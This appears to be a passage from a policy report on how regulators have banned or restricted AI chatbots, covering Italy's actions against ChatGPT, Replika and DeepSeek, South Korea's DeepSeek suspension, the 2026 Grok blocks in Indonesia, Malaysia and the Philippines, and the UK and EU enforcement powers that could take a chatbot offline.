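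Requests to correct or erase personal data also leave the model largely unchanged. When someone asks OpenAI to erase their data, the company stops ChatGPT from repeating it and filters it out of future training. When someone reports a false statement, OpenAI tries to correct it with further training and, if that fails, blocks the information from appearing in answers. In November 2024 the Garante wrote that the problem of inaccurate output was far from solved.

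Responding to the order did take OpenAI some effort. The company said it had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023 and had to answer many data protection authorities within a very short time. Managers and engineers who were busy with regulators had less time for other work. But nothing in the Garante's decision suggests that this work delayed any model.

### The earlier order against Replika

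The Garante had issued the same kind of urgent order eight weeks before its ChatGPT order. On 2 February 2023 it told Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. It was concerned about children and emotionally vulnerable people, and Replika had no working age check. It also said Luka could not use a contract as its legal basis for processing children's data, because children cannot make such a contract. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million.

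The Replika order makes it less likely that the ChatGPT ban was a panicked reaction to the leak or to the previous day's open letter. The Garante took a procedure that had just worked on one chatbot and applied it to a much bigger one. The Replika order also affected Luka's business more directly than the ChatGPT ban affected OpenAI's, because Luka sold intimate conversation. Even so, as Dewitte observed, erotic role-play soon returned for paying subscribers.

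### The fine

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT's return and formally charged OpenAI on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as its establishment in the EU, which made Ireland the lead authority. The Garante continued its case and decided on 2 November to fine OpenAI €15 million. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

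The fine had three parts:

- €9 million for failing to inform people, to settle on a legal basis in time and to check ages
- €5.68 million for disobeying the order to run an agreed information campaign
- €320,000 for not reporting the leak to the Garante

More than a third of the fine was for a mishandled publicity campaign, and about 2% was for the leak that had started the case. The total was 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue for 2023, or less than six days' revenue. The law allowed fines of up to 4% of revenue, about €38 million, for the most serious breaches.

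The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI's first draft of the required assessment dated from 24 February 2023, nearly three months after the launch. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest was a valid basis for training. It sent that question and the accuracy of ChatGPT's output to the Irish regulator because it considered them continuing matters, and kept only the breaches that it considered complete before 15 February 2024.

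OpenAI appealed the fine described in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025). The appeal automatically suspended the order to run a campaign. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

### Why the court annulled it

On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. Judge Damiana Colla examined only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, which was that the Garante had no authority to decide the case. The reasoning became public on 28 May.

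The GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that sets up in the EU while a case against it is under way. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), therefore relies on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board. According to the opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority, and only a final decision permanently settles which authority is competent. The Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024 but had not finished them by 15 February, so the judge concluded that it should have sent the entire file to Ireland then.

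The Garante countered that it could still punish breaches that were already over, because the opinion was, by its own description, "mainly" about breaches that continue over time. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also thought it unworkable to separate finished breaches from continuing ones, since a court would have to study the merits of a case to find out which authority was allowed to hear it. She noted that other national authorities had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland. She made each side pay its own costs because the question was new.

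Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find this unconvincing. They note that the court explained how Italy lost its authority but not how Ireland could have gained any over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If Ireland has no authority either, nobody can punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. They call this an "enforcement vacuum" and suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

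The law firm ADVANT Nctm is less worried. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), it expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged breaches and writes that the file "merely changes hands". That is plausible for the questions about training and accuracy, which are still open and which Italy had already sent to Ireland, but much less certain for the unreported leak or the missing paperwork at launch. Any gap in enforcement would therefore affect punishment for past conduct more than control over what OpenAI does now.

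As of June, the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court (PPC Land, 2026), but it does not appear to have done so. It is also uncertain whether Ireland will act on the Italian files.

### What a national authority can still do

The judgment concerned a fine and did not find the March 2023 ban unlawful. The judge mentioned three exceptions to the one-stop-shop that leave national authorities some power over a company with an Irish establishment. A national authority may handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, although such cases will be rare for a chatbot with users all over Europe. It may also act if the lead authority declines to, and it may take urgent provisional measures under Article 66.

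Article 66 is the most important exception for bans. The ChatGPT ban lasted 29 days, well under Article 66's three-month limit, so Italy could in principle impose a similar one on OpenAI again. It would have to show exceptional urgency under Article 66, which it did not have to do in 2023. It would also have less leverage in the negotiations, since OpenAI would know that the ban would expire and that another authority would make the lasting decision.

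Each national authority keeps its full powers over a company with no establishment in the EU. Italy relied on this for its DeepSeek order in January 2025, the first event listed in the Garante's review of its work in 2025 (2026). But Christakis and Monga warn that such a company could do what OpenAI did. If it obtained recognition of an EU establishment a month before one of the authorities fined it, every pending national case would end under the Rome court's reasoning.

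There is little evidence that OpenAI planned this outcome. The company incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the ban, and said it had been preparing to do so before the leak. The judge made no finding about its motives. But other companies can now follow the same course on purpose.

### Quick compliance and no lasting penalty

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) gives the case for and against the Italian action. The favourable view is that the law worked, because within weeks one regulator got OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check to a product with hundreds of millions of users. The Italian action and investigations elsewhere also pushed OpenAI to set up in Europe and write a separate European privacy policy. The article concludes that OpenAI would not have done any of this voluntarily.

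The Italian ban led OpenAI to add age checks, give people who had never used ChatGPT the right to object, and explain much more clearly how it trained its models. It is hard to see why the company would otherwise have done all of that by the end of April. But the ban can't be credited with every change, since OpenAI was already setting up in Ireland and already had an opt-out for users.

On the other view, very little of the Italian case remains. The fine is void, OpenAI never had to run the six-month campaign, and no court has ruled on whether its training was lawful. By March 2026 no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, although an official from one had said shortly after the Italian fine that its decision was ready. PPC Land describes the Rome judgment as part of a wider pattern in which companies have overturned or are contesting about €2.8 billion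 of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018. Some of the contested fines may survive.

Both views are largely right, because they describe different measures. The ban cut OpenAI off from the whole Italian market at once, and OpenAI could get back in by changing some web pages and forms. The fine came nineteen months later and amounted to less than a week's revenue, and payment could be delayed by an appeal. A temporary ban is therefore a stronger tool than a fine for a regulator that wants a company to change its product.

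OpenAI got the ban lifted easily, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to slow AI development. The company regained its Italian users without giving up any training data it already had. A ruling that legitimate interest does not cover training on personal data from the web would be far more serious, but that decision is now up to Ireland. The European Commission has meanwhile proposed changes to the GDPR that would make it easier to rely on legitimate interest for AI training.

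Ireland has obtained larger concessions on training than Italy did, and without a ban. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to delay training on the public posts of European adults, and the pause lasted nearly a year. That August it took X to court for training the chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

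## DeepSeek: bans on a company outside the regulator's reach

OpenAI negotiated to get its Italian users back. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, had less reason to negotiate with a foreign regulator. It has no offices outside China, and its chatbot is free, so a ban means losing users but not subscriptions.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it said matched OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost. Within days its app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI needed so much expensive hardware.

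Regulators took four months to act against ChatGPT, but they reacted to DeepSeek within days. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) lists inquiries, complaints or public warnings in thirteen EU countries by mid-February. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority, so campaigners could choose where to complain. Marco Scialdone of the consumer group Euroconsumers says in Andrews's *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances* that the group started with Italy because the Garante was likely to take up the case.

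### Italy: an order without conditions

On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, what they trained their models on and whether they stored data in China. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

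The last claim was weak. A foreign website does not fall under the GDPR merely because Europeans can open it, but DeepSeek had offered its app in Italian stores, and people who had already registered could still log in. On 30 January the Garante banned the companies from processing the data of people in Italy. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) cited a privacy policy available only in English, the lack of a clear legal basis for processing data, storage in China without the required safeguards, and the lack of an EU representative, a contact the GDPR requires most foreign companies serving Europeans to have.

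The Garante used the same power it had used against ChatGPT. This time it called the restriction "definitive", although its investigation had only just begun, and it listed no changes that would get the restriction lifted. It threatened the companies with fines and criminal penalties if they disobeyed.

DeepSeek had already withdrawn the app before the order, which changed little. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the website and installed copies of the app kept working. The order applied only to the two companies and did not require Italian internet providers to block the site.

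Another Italian authority, the AGCM, which enforces competition and consumer law, opened a case against DeepSeek in April 2025 because the company did not clearly warn users that its answers might be false. This time DeepSeek attended a hearing and offered commitments through a Milan law firm. In December the AGCM made them binding and closed the case without finding a breach (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek promised warnings and terms of use in Italian for visitors with Italian internet addresses, which the AGCM called the site's first customisation for any country. It also promised to filter its training data more carefully and train its models further to reduce false answers, a commitment that added to its development work.

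On 10 December, during the case and more than ten months after the privacy order, AGCM officials recorded the chatbot's replies to several questions, including a friendly answer to "how are you?" in Italian. In April 2026, the AGCM announced that the Italian warnings were in place (AGCM (2026)). Christakis and Raj described the privacy ban as still in force in January 2026, and neither the Garante nor DeepSeek appears to have announced an end to it since. DeepSeek has thus adapted its service to one Italian authority's rules after another authority had told it to stop providing that service.

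### South Korea: ten weeks of changes

DeepSeek's app launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025. By the fourth week of the month, about 1.2 million people there were using it on smartphones, second only to ChatGPT, according to an analysis quoted in Value The Markets' *Downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps paused in South Korea over privacy concerns*.

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), sent DeepSeek questions on 31 January. DeepSeek admitted that it had failed to consider Korean law when it launched worldwide, and it appointed a local representative. On 15 February, DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean stores at the PIPC's recommendation.

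Some reports called this a ban, but it stopped only new downloads. People could still use the website or an app they had already installed, though the PIPC urged them not to enter personal information, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended*. DeepSeek then made a series of changes while the PIPC inspected the service:

- On 17 March it let users keep their prompts out of training.
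- On 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean.
- On 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company owned by ByteDance.
- During the inspection it also added an age check and fixed security flaws.

On 24 April the PIPC said that DeepSeek had at first sent users' data and prompts abroad without permission. It told the company to delete the prompts it had passed on, to establish a legal basis for future transfers and to keep its Korean policy public. The app returned on 28 April, a little over ten weeks after its removal, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025).

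Accounts differ on how fully DeepSeek complied. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the company partially accepted the recommendations. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted them, which made them legally binding, and that the PIPC planned inspections at least twice a year. No second suspension appears to have followed.

DeepSeek's changes in Korea closely resemble those OpenAI made in Italy in 2023, and neither company had to retrain a model. As of January 2026, DeepSeek had not clearly offered Europeans a similar way to opt out of having their data used for training.

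### Why South Korea got more than Italy

Christakis and Raj attribute the difference to credible penalties, a local representative and the value of the market. The PIPC had a reputation for severity because it had ordered the destruction of AI models in an earlier case involving the payment service Kakao Pay. DeepSeek could therefore have feared a worse penalty than removal from an app store. But Italy also threatened penalties, and either country would have struggled to enforce them against a company with offices only in China.

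The local representative is a weaker explanation. It gave the PIPC someone to deal with, which Andrews reported might give the PIPC more leverage than European regulators had. But DeepSeek appointed the representative after the PIPC began asking questions, so the appointment was partly a result of cooperation. South Korea tightened its rules on representatives in April 2025, after DeepSeek had made most of its changes.

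The value of the market fits the events of early 2025 better. DeepSeek had quickly become popular in South Korea, while it told the Garante it had no plans for Italy. Later that year, however, it hired Italian lawyers and promised the AGCM an Italian version of its site, so it evidently saw some value in the Italian market.

The authorities also asked for different things. The PIPC and the AGCM could accept changes that a small company could make in weeks. In May 2025 Greece's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, and it named a firm in Vienna within a week. The Garante's order did not set DeepSeek a task like this. Christakis and Raj add that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1 and may have been unable to answer a dozen regulators at once.

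If DeepSeek complies with demands that are specific and cheap to meet, regulators can get privacy notices and age checks from it fairly easily. They are much less likely to get changes that would disrupt its main business.

### Berlin: asking Apple and Google to act

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection authority asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending Germans' data to China, meet the legal requirements for such transfers, or remove its app from German stores. DeepSeek did not comply.

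The authority then turned to companies it could reach more easily. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets anyone notify a platform of content they consider illegal, and the platform must then review the notice and decide what to do. The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) sent such notices on 27 June to the Irish subsidiaries of Apple and Google, which run the app stores. Three other German data protection authorities supported the move.

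An Article 16 notice is not an order, and Apple and Google left the app in place. They may have had a sound legal reason. Berlin argued that DeepSeek was breaching Article 46 of the GDPR, which requires safeguards for transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. But under European Data Protection Board guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from its users is not making a "transfer". Christakis and Raj therefore think Berlin may have relied on the wrong part of the law, although DeepSeek could still be breaching other duties, such as keeping data secure, which the Garante cited.

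Regulators have a good argument for going through the app stores, because Apple and Google have European subsidiaries and a lot to lose in Europe. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this makes the companies judge complex privacy disputes, and that an app could become "illegal" in one EU country but stay acceptable in another.

DeepSeek was still in the German app stores in January 2026, and no removal appears to have followed.

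### Bans on government devices

Governments were much more successful at restricting use by their own staff, because an employer can block a site on its network without DeepSeek's cooperation. Taiwan, Japan, Belgium, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and several South Korean ministries restricted official use, though the scope of their rules varied considerably.

| Authority | Date | What it restricted |
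|---|---|---|
| US Navy | 24 January 2025 | Any use by its members, for work or personally |
| US Department of Defense | 28 January 2025 | Access from its unclassified network |
| India's finance ministry | 29 January 2025 | All AI tools on office devices, including ChatGPT |
| Virginia | 11 February 2025 | Use on state devices and state wireless networks, including at public universities |
| Australia | February 2025 | Apps, websites and other DeepSeek products on federal government systems |
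| Denmark's parliament | 4 March 2025 | Use on work devices |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Order dated 24 July 2026, published 20 October | Purchase and use by civilian federal agencies |

Most of these authorities feared that China's government could obtain official data, because DeepSeek stores users' input in China and must obey Chinese law. Virginia also cited research that found code in the app capable of sending login details to China Mobile, a state-owned company banned from operating in the United States. Oregon objected to a statement in DeepSeek's privacy policy that the company collected typing patterns, which could identify people. DeepSeek later told the PIPC that it had never collected typing patterns.

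A security ban is harder to end than a privacy ban, because it is based on DeepSeek being Chinese, which the company can't easily change. None of the device bans in the table came with a list of changes DeepSeek could make to get it lifted.

Running an open-weight model on one's own computers removes the most obvious risk, which is that prompts are sent to China. India's technology minister suggested hosting DeepSeek's model on Indian servers for this reason. The United States has been stricter. The University of Idaho, citing Department of Energy requirements, banned even downloaded DeepSeek models on the department's devices.

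Homeland Security's 2026 order extends this approach to the whole civilian government. It relies on a 2018 law under which a federal council reviews suppliers that may threaten national security and recommends whether to exclude them. Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, while the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence decide for their own agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have, though they can request exceptions. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

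An American software firm that builds on DeepSeek's free model may therefore have to replace it to keep its federal customers. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that such products are difficult to trace and that the order does not affect private computers or personal use. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of breaching an understanding between the two countries' presidents, according to Blasting News' *Cina* (2026).

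Device bans can influence organizations they don't cover. After Australia announced its ban, the telecoms companies Telstra, Optus and TPG barred DeepSeek from work devices. Toyota and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries did the same after Japan restricted its ministries' use of it. These companies had trade secrets to protect, so they could have barred DeepSeek even without a government ban.

### What the adoption figures measure

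DeepSeek's models spread quickly as these restrictions accumulated. Downloads of the models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models. Christakis and Raj use this figure as evidence that regulation did not slow DeepSeek's growth worldwide.

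But model downloads don't measure use of the banned app. One person may download a model and never run it, while a company may download it once and serve thousands of customers. The Italian order and the Korean suspension applied to DeepSeek's own service, so they covered neither case. Downloads were also much lower before R1 made the company famous. The increase is good evidence that service bans do not stop an open-weight model from spreading, but it doesn't measure how many people in Italy stopped using DeepSeek's chatbot.

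Microsoft's estimates, published in January 2026, are closer to actual use. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia, 25% in Iran, 23% in Syria and between 11% and 18% in several African countries. Its use remained low in North America and Europe.

Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation at least partly restrained DeepSeek in the West. That is plausible, especially for government staff and employees of cautious companies. But use was low across Europe even though most countries there had only restricted government devices or warned the public. Europeans also had ChatGPT and other good chatbots. A better test would compare use in Italy, where the app became unavailable in app stores, with use in Germany, where it stayed available, before and after January 2025.

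The high shares elsewhere also have explanations largely unrelated to European privacy law. American services are restricted or unavailable in China, Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Syria. In parts of Africa, DeepSeek's price matters a great deal, and some Huawei phones come with it installed. DeepSeek's growth in these countries shows that it could grow without the West, but not that Western bans caused that growth.

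Neither set of figures measures revenue, which matters most to the argument that bans make AI a worse investment. DeepSeek charges no subscription for its chatbot, so a ban cuts off no subscription revenue, and anyone may use its open-weight models without paying. In January 2026, a year after the Italian order, the company was preparing to release its next model.

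## Network blocks and platform law, from the Grok blocks to the EU AI Act

DeepSeek's website kept working after Italy's order against the company because the order bound two Chinese companies and no Italian internet provider. A network block binds the internet providers, which usually obey quickly because they have offices and staff in the country and answer to its communications regulator. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of women and children. Britain and the European Union investigated the same images under laws that allow very large fines, and neither appears to have reached a decision by early December.

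### How a network block works

To block a chatbot, a regulator needs a law that lets it restrict online content, but the law need not mention AI. Indonesia relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation on private online services, which, according to ANTARA (2026), lets the government restrict platforms that fail to moderate prohibited content. Malaysia cited its 1998 Communications and Multimedia Act. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, notes that all three governments had previously restricted sites over matters such as pornography, gambling and illegal sales, so they already had the legal and technical means to act fast.

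In the Philippines, the technology ministry asked the telecoms regulator, which instructs internet providers, on 16 January to block Grok nationwide within 24 hours. The ministry cited the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026). The regulator met the deadline, apparently without going to court first.

Providers can carry out the instruction in several ways. When someone types a web address, their device looks up the site's numerical address in a directory called the domain name system. Most people use their provider's directory, so the provider can return the address of its own warning page instead. It can also refuse to carry traffic to the site's numerical address, or cut any connection in which it sees the site's name. BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026) reported that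 customers of the Philippine provider Globe who tried to open grok.com got a browser warning that the site's security certificate belonged to "forbiddenaccess.globe.com.ph". This would be expected if Globe had redirected them to its own server.

Users can get around the first of these methods by switching to another company's directory, and a VPN usually defeats all three because the provider sees only a connection to the VPN.

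Grok was also harder to block than most chatbots because it works inside X, Musk's social network, as well as on its own website and app. Connections to X are encrypted, so an internet provider can see that a customer is using X but generally can't tell what they are doing there. The provider may have to either block all of X or leave Grok available on it. Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said his country's restriction applied to Grok but not to X, according to Bernama's *OBSCENE CONTENT* (2026). In the Philippines, BitPinas found that people could still use Grok on X after grok.com became inaccessible, although some users of X's mobile app saw a connection error when they tried the chatbot. Grok's availability on X was a serious gap because users were posting the images there.

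### Three blocks in a week

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok edit photographs of real people, some of them children, to remove their clothes or put them in sexual positions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. She also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot was growing towards an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

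Governments at first asked X to deal with the problem itself. On 2 January, India's IT ministry told the company to review Grok's technology and governance, according to LexisNexis' *IT Ministry orders X to ‘audit’ and cease morphed pictures of women* (2026). Malaysia's regulator, the MCMC, sent formal notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. TechNode Global (2026) reported that X, in its replies, relied mainly on users to report bad images, and that the MCMC thought this did nothing about the risks in the tool's design.

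Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January, Malaysia on Sunday and the Philippines the following Friday. xAI responded to the Associated Press's request for comment with an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies", according to Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*.

*Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) called the two countries the first in the world to ban access to Grok. Turkey had taken a narrower step in July 2025, when a court in Ankara restricted Grok content on X after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, among others. The order appears to have covered about 50 posts, and people in Turkey could still use the chatbot, although some headlines called the order a ban on Grok.

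The three Asian blocks were conditional bans. Malaysia promised to restore access once xAI had effective safeguards, and Indonesia summoned X to explain what technical measures it would take. All three governments lifted their blocks within about three weeks:

- The Philippines restored access on 21 January, after five days. Its cybercrime agency said xAI had promised to disable features that could create deepfakes and to exclude pornography entirely, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026).
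- Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after twelve days and a meeting with X's representatives. The MCMC said the company had put "additional preventive and safety measures" in place, as quoted in ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026).
- Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after 22 days, on the strength of a written commitment from X. It threatened to suspend Grok again if it found violations, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

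These descriptions are too vague for an outsider to check whether the company kept its word. The Philippine description is also broader than X's own announcement. An official said Grok would no longer allow "any content manipulation", but X had promised only to stop one kind of image editing.

### What changed worldwide, and why

xAI made its first change before any country had blocked Grok. On 8 or 9 January it limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Similar tools were still available through the separate Grok website, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*. The limit also gave people a reason to buy a subscription.

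More importantly, X said by 15 January that it had stopped the Grok account on its network "globally" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It said it would also block some images only in countries where they were illegal, according to FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*.

The Philippine block began on 16 January, so it can't have caused either change. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks may have contributed to the second, but X was under pressure from much larger markets in the same week. Britain's regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and the British government announced that it would make it a crime to supply tools for creating nude images without consent. JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X* lists California, Australia, India and China among the other jurisdictions that had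 acted against AI deepfakes by late January. If the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks had been X's main concern, it could have changed Grok only in those two countries. The blocks probably added to the pressure, but there is no good way to separate their effect from that of other governments' actions.

The blocks had a clearer effect on how X treated the regulators. Malaysia had received what its minister called pro forma answers from X, but ten days after blocking Grok it got a meeting about compliance with Malaysian law.

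Trajano supports early action by Southeast Asian governments but warns that bans by single countries could push harmful images to less regulated services or lead users to find ways around restrictions. She prefers common regional standards, including risk assessments before a company enters the market. These standards would require more of xAI than the January blocks did. As in the Italian case against OpenAI, none of the publicly reported conditions required xAI to retrain a model or delay a new one.

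### The British and European investigations

Britain did not ban Grok, although Trajano refers in passing to its "banning of Grok". Ofcom, the communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by the 9th. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content (Ofcom, 2026). In February it announced that its researchers would test X and Grok through accounts Ofcom managed, according to Digital Policy Alert.

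By 14 October the investigation had produced one change. Ofcom found that accounts that had not passed an age check could sometimes show pornography on X, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the problem as unrelated to the Grok reports that led to the case. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection duties to focus on illegal content, on which it was still gathering evidence.

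The investigation concerns X because the Act covers only some of what chatbots do. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act applies to a chatbot, it generally does not cover images the chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other. Ofcom could therefore investigate the spread of Grok's images on X but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. The same limit would apply to using the Act against a chatbot for what it tells a user in a private conversation.

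Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, does not have this problem. On 3 February it opened its own investigation into X and xAI, covering Grok's development and use. This investigation is more relevant to slowing AI because it could lead to findings about how xAI built its models.

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) sets out two questions: whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's functions to the network. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none assesses Grok as a risk. One rates the spread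 of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

The Commission was less impressed than the Asian regulators by X's January changes. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* reports that an official told reporters the changes had not convinced the Commission. But the case still had no outcome when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, more than ten months later. She argues that if the Commission can't enforce the law over child sexual abuse images, which are plainly illegal, it has little hope with more disputed harms such as disinformation. She adds that the US administration is pressing European regulators to relax their enforcement.

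Ten months is not unusually long for such a case. The Commission opened its first DSA investigation into X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later for breaching transparency rules. A slow process gives the company a chance to answer and makes the decision more likely to survive an appeal. The Garante lost its whole decision against OpenAI on procedural grounds. But this process is too slow to protect people from a tool that can produce thousands of images in a few days.

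### What British and EU authorities could order

Britain and the EU have legal powers to take a chatbot offline, but only under strict conditions. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have used any of the powers in this table to do so.

| Power | Conditions | Who decides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act: court-ordered block | Serious, continuing breach that risks significant harm to people in the UK | A court, at Ofcom's request | March 2025 for duties on illegal content; July 2025 for duties to children |
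| DSA: interim measures | Apparent breach by a very large platform and an urgent risk of serious damage to users | European Commission | August 2023 for the first very large platforms |
| DSA: temporary access restriction | Serious harm that other powers cannot stop, involving a crime that threatens life or safety | A national court, at a regulator's request | February 2024 |
| AI Act: withdrawal of a system | Breach by a system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | A national authority, or the Commission's AI Office | August 2026 |
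| AI Act: withdrawal of a model | Commission considers withdrawal necessary and appropriate | European Commission | August 2026 |

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom normally gathers evidence, issues a provisional decision, considers the company's reply and then makes a final decision. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If a serious breach continues, Ofcom can ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from the service. If that would not be enough, the court can order internet providers to block the service. A court can also issue interim orders before the case ends. Ofcom says it is unlikely to seek blocks routinely, because they affect freedom of expression.

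Ofcom's long case against a suicide forum reportedly linked to more than 130 deaths in Britain shows how hard it is to use the power to seek a court-ordered block. The forum had blocked British visitors itself, but Ofcom thought the block did not work reliably, issued a provisional decision and began to prepare a court application. It gave up in July 2026 because the forum's own block was by then keeping out most British users, which left Ofcom no basis for asking a court to order another, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits*. Ofcom now wants the government to consider strengthening the power. A chatbot company could probably also avoid a British court order by geo-blocking the country. British users would still lose the chatbot, but the company would decide when to restore their access.

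Under the Digital Services Act, the faster of the Commission's two routes is an interim measure, which it can order during an investigation. When it opened the Grok case, the Commission said it might order one if X made no meaningful adjustments, according to IT-Online. Officials said such a measure could include suspending the chatbot, according to Particle's news summary *EU Opens DSA Probe Into X Over Grok Deepfakes*. X's January changes, even if inadequate, would have made it harder for the Commission to show that the matter was still urgent.

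The slower route is a temporary restriction on access under Articles 51 and 82. The Commission must first exhaust its other powers, including fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. It then asks the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU establishment to act. For X, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The regulator demands a plan from the company's management and, if the plan fails, asks an Irish court to restrict access for four weeks, which the court can allow to be extended. A restriction requires a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Child sexual abuse images might meet that requirement, but a complaint about privacy or copyright almost certainly would not.

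The AI Act gives regulators powers over AI systems and models themselves. The AI Office and national authorities started enforcing it on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Amendments known as the digital omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. But ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* explains that most of the provisions on governance and penalties kept their original dates. The delay therefore did not postpone the powers in the table.

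Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority that has reason to think an AI system is dangerous must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority tells the company to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The company usually has at most 15 working days to do so. If it does not comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, and if nobody objects within three months, or 30 days for practices the Act prohibits outright, the other countries must take similar measures. When one company makes both the chatbot and the model behind it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises the chatbot.

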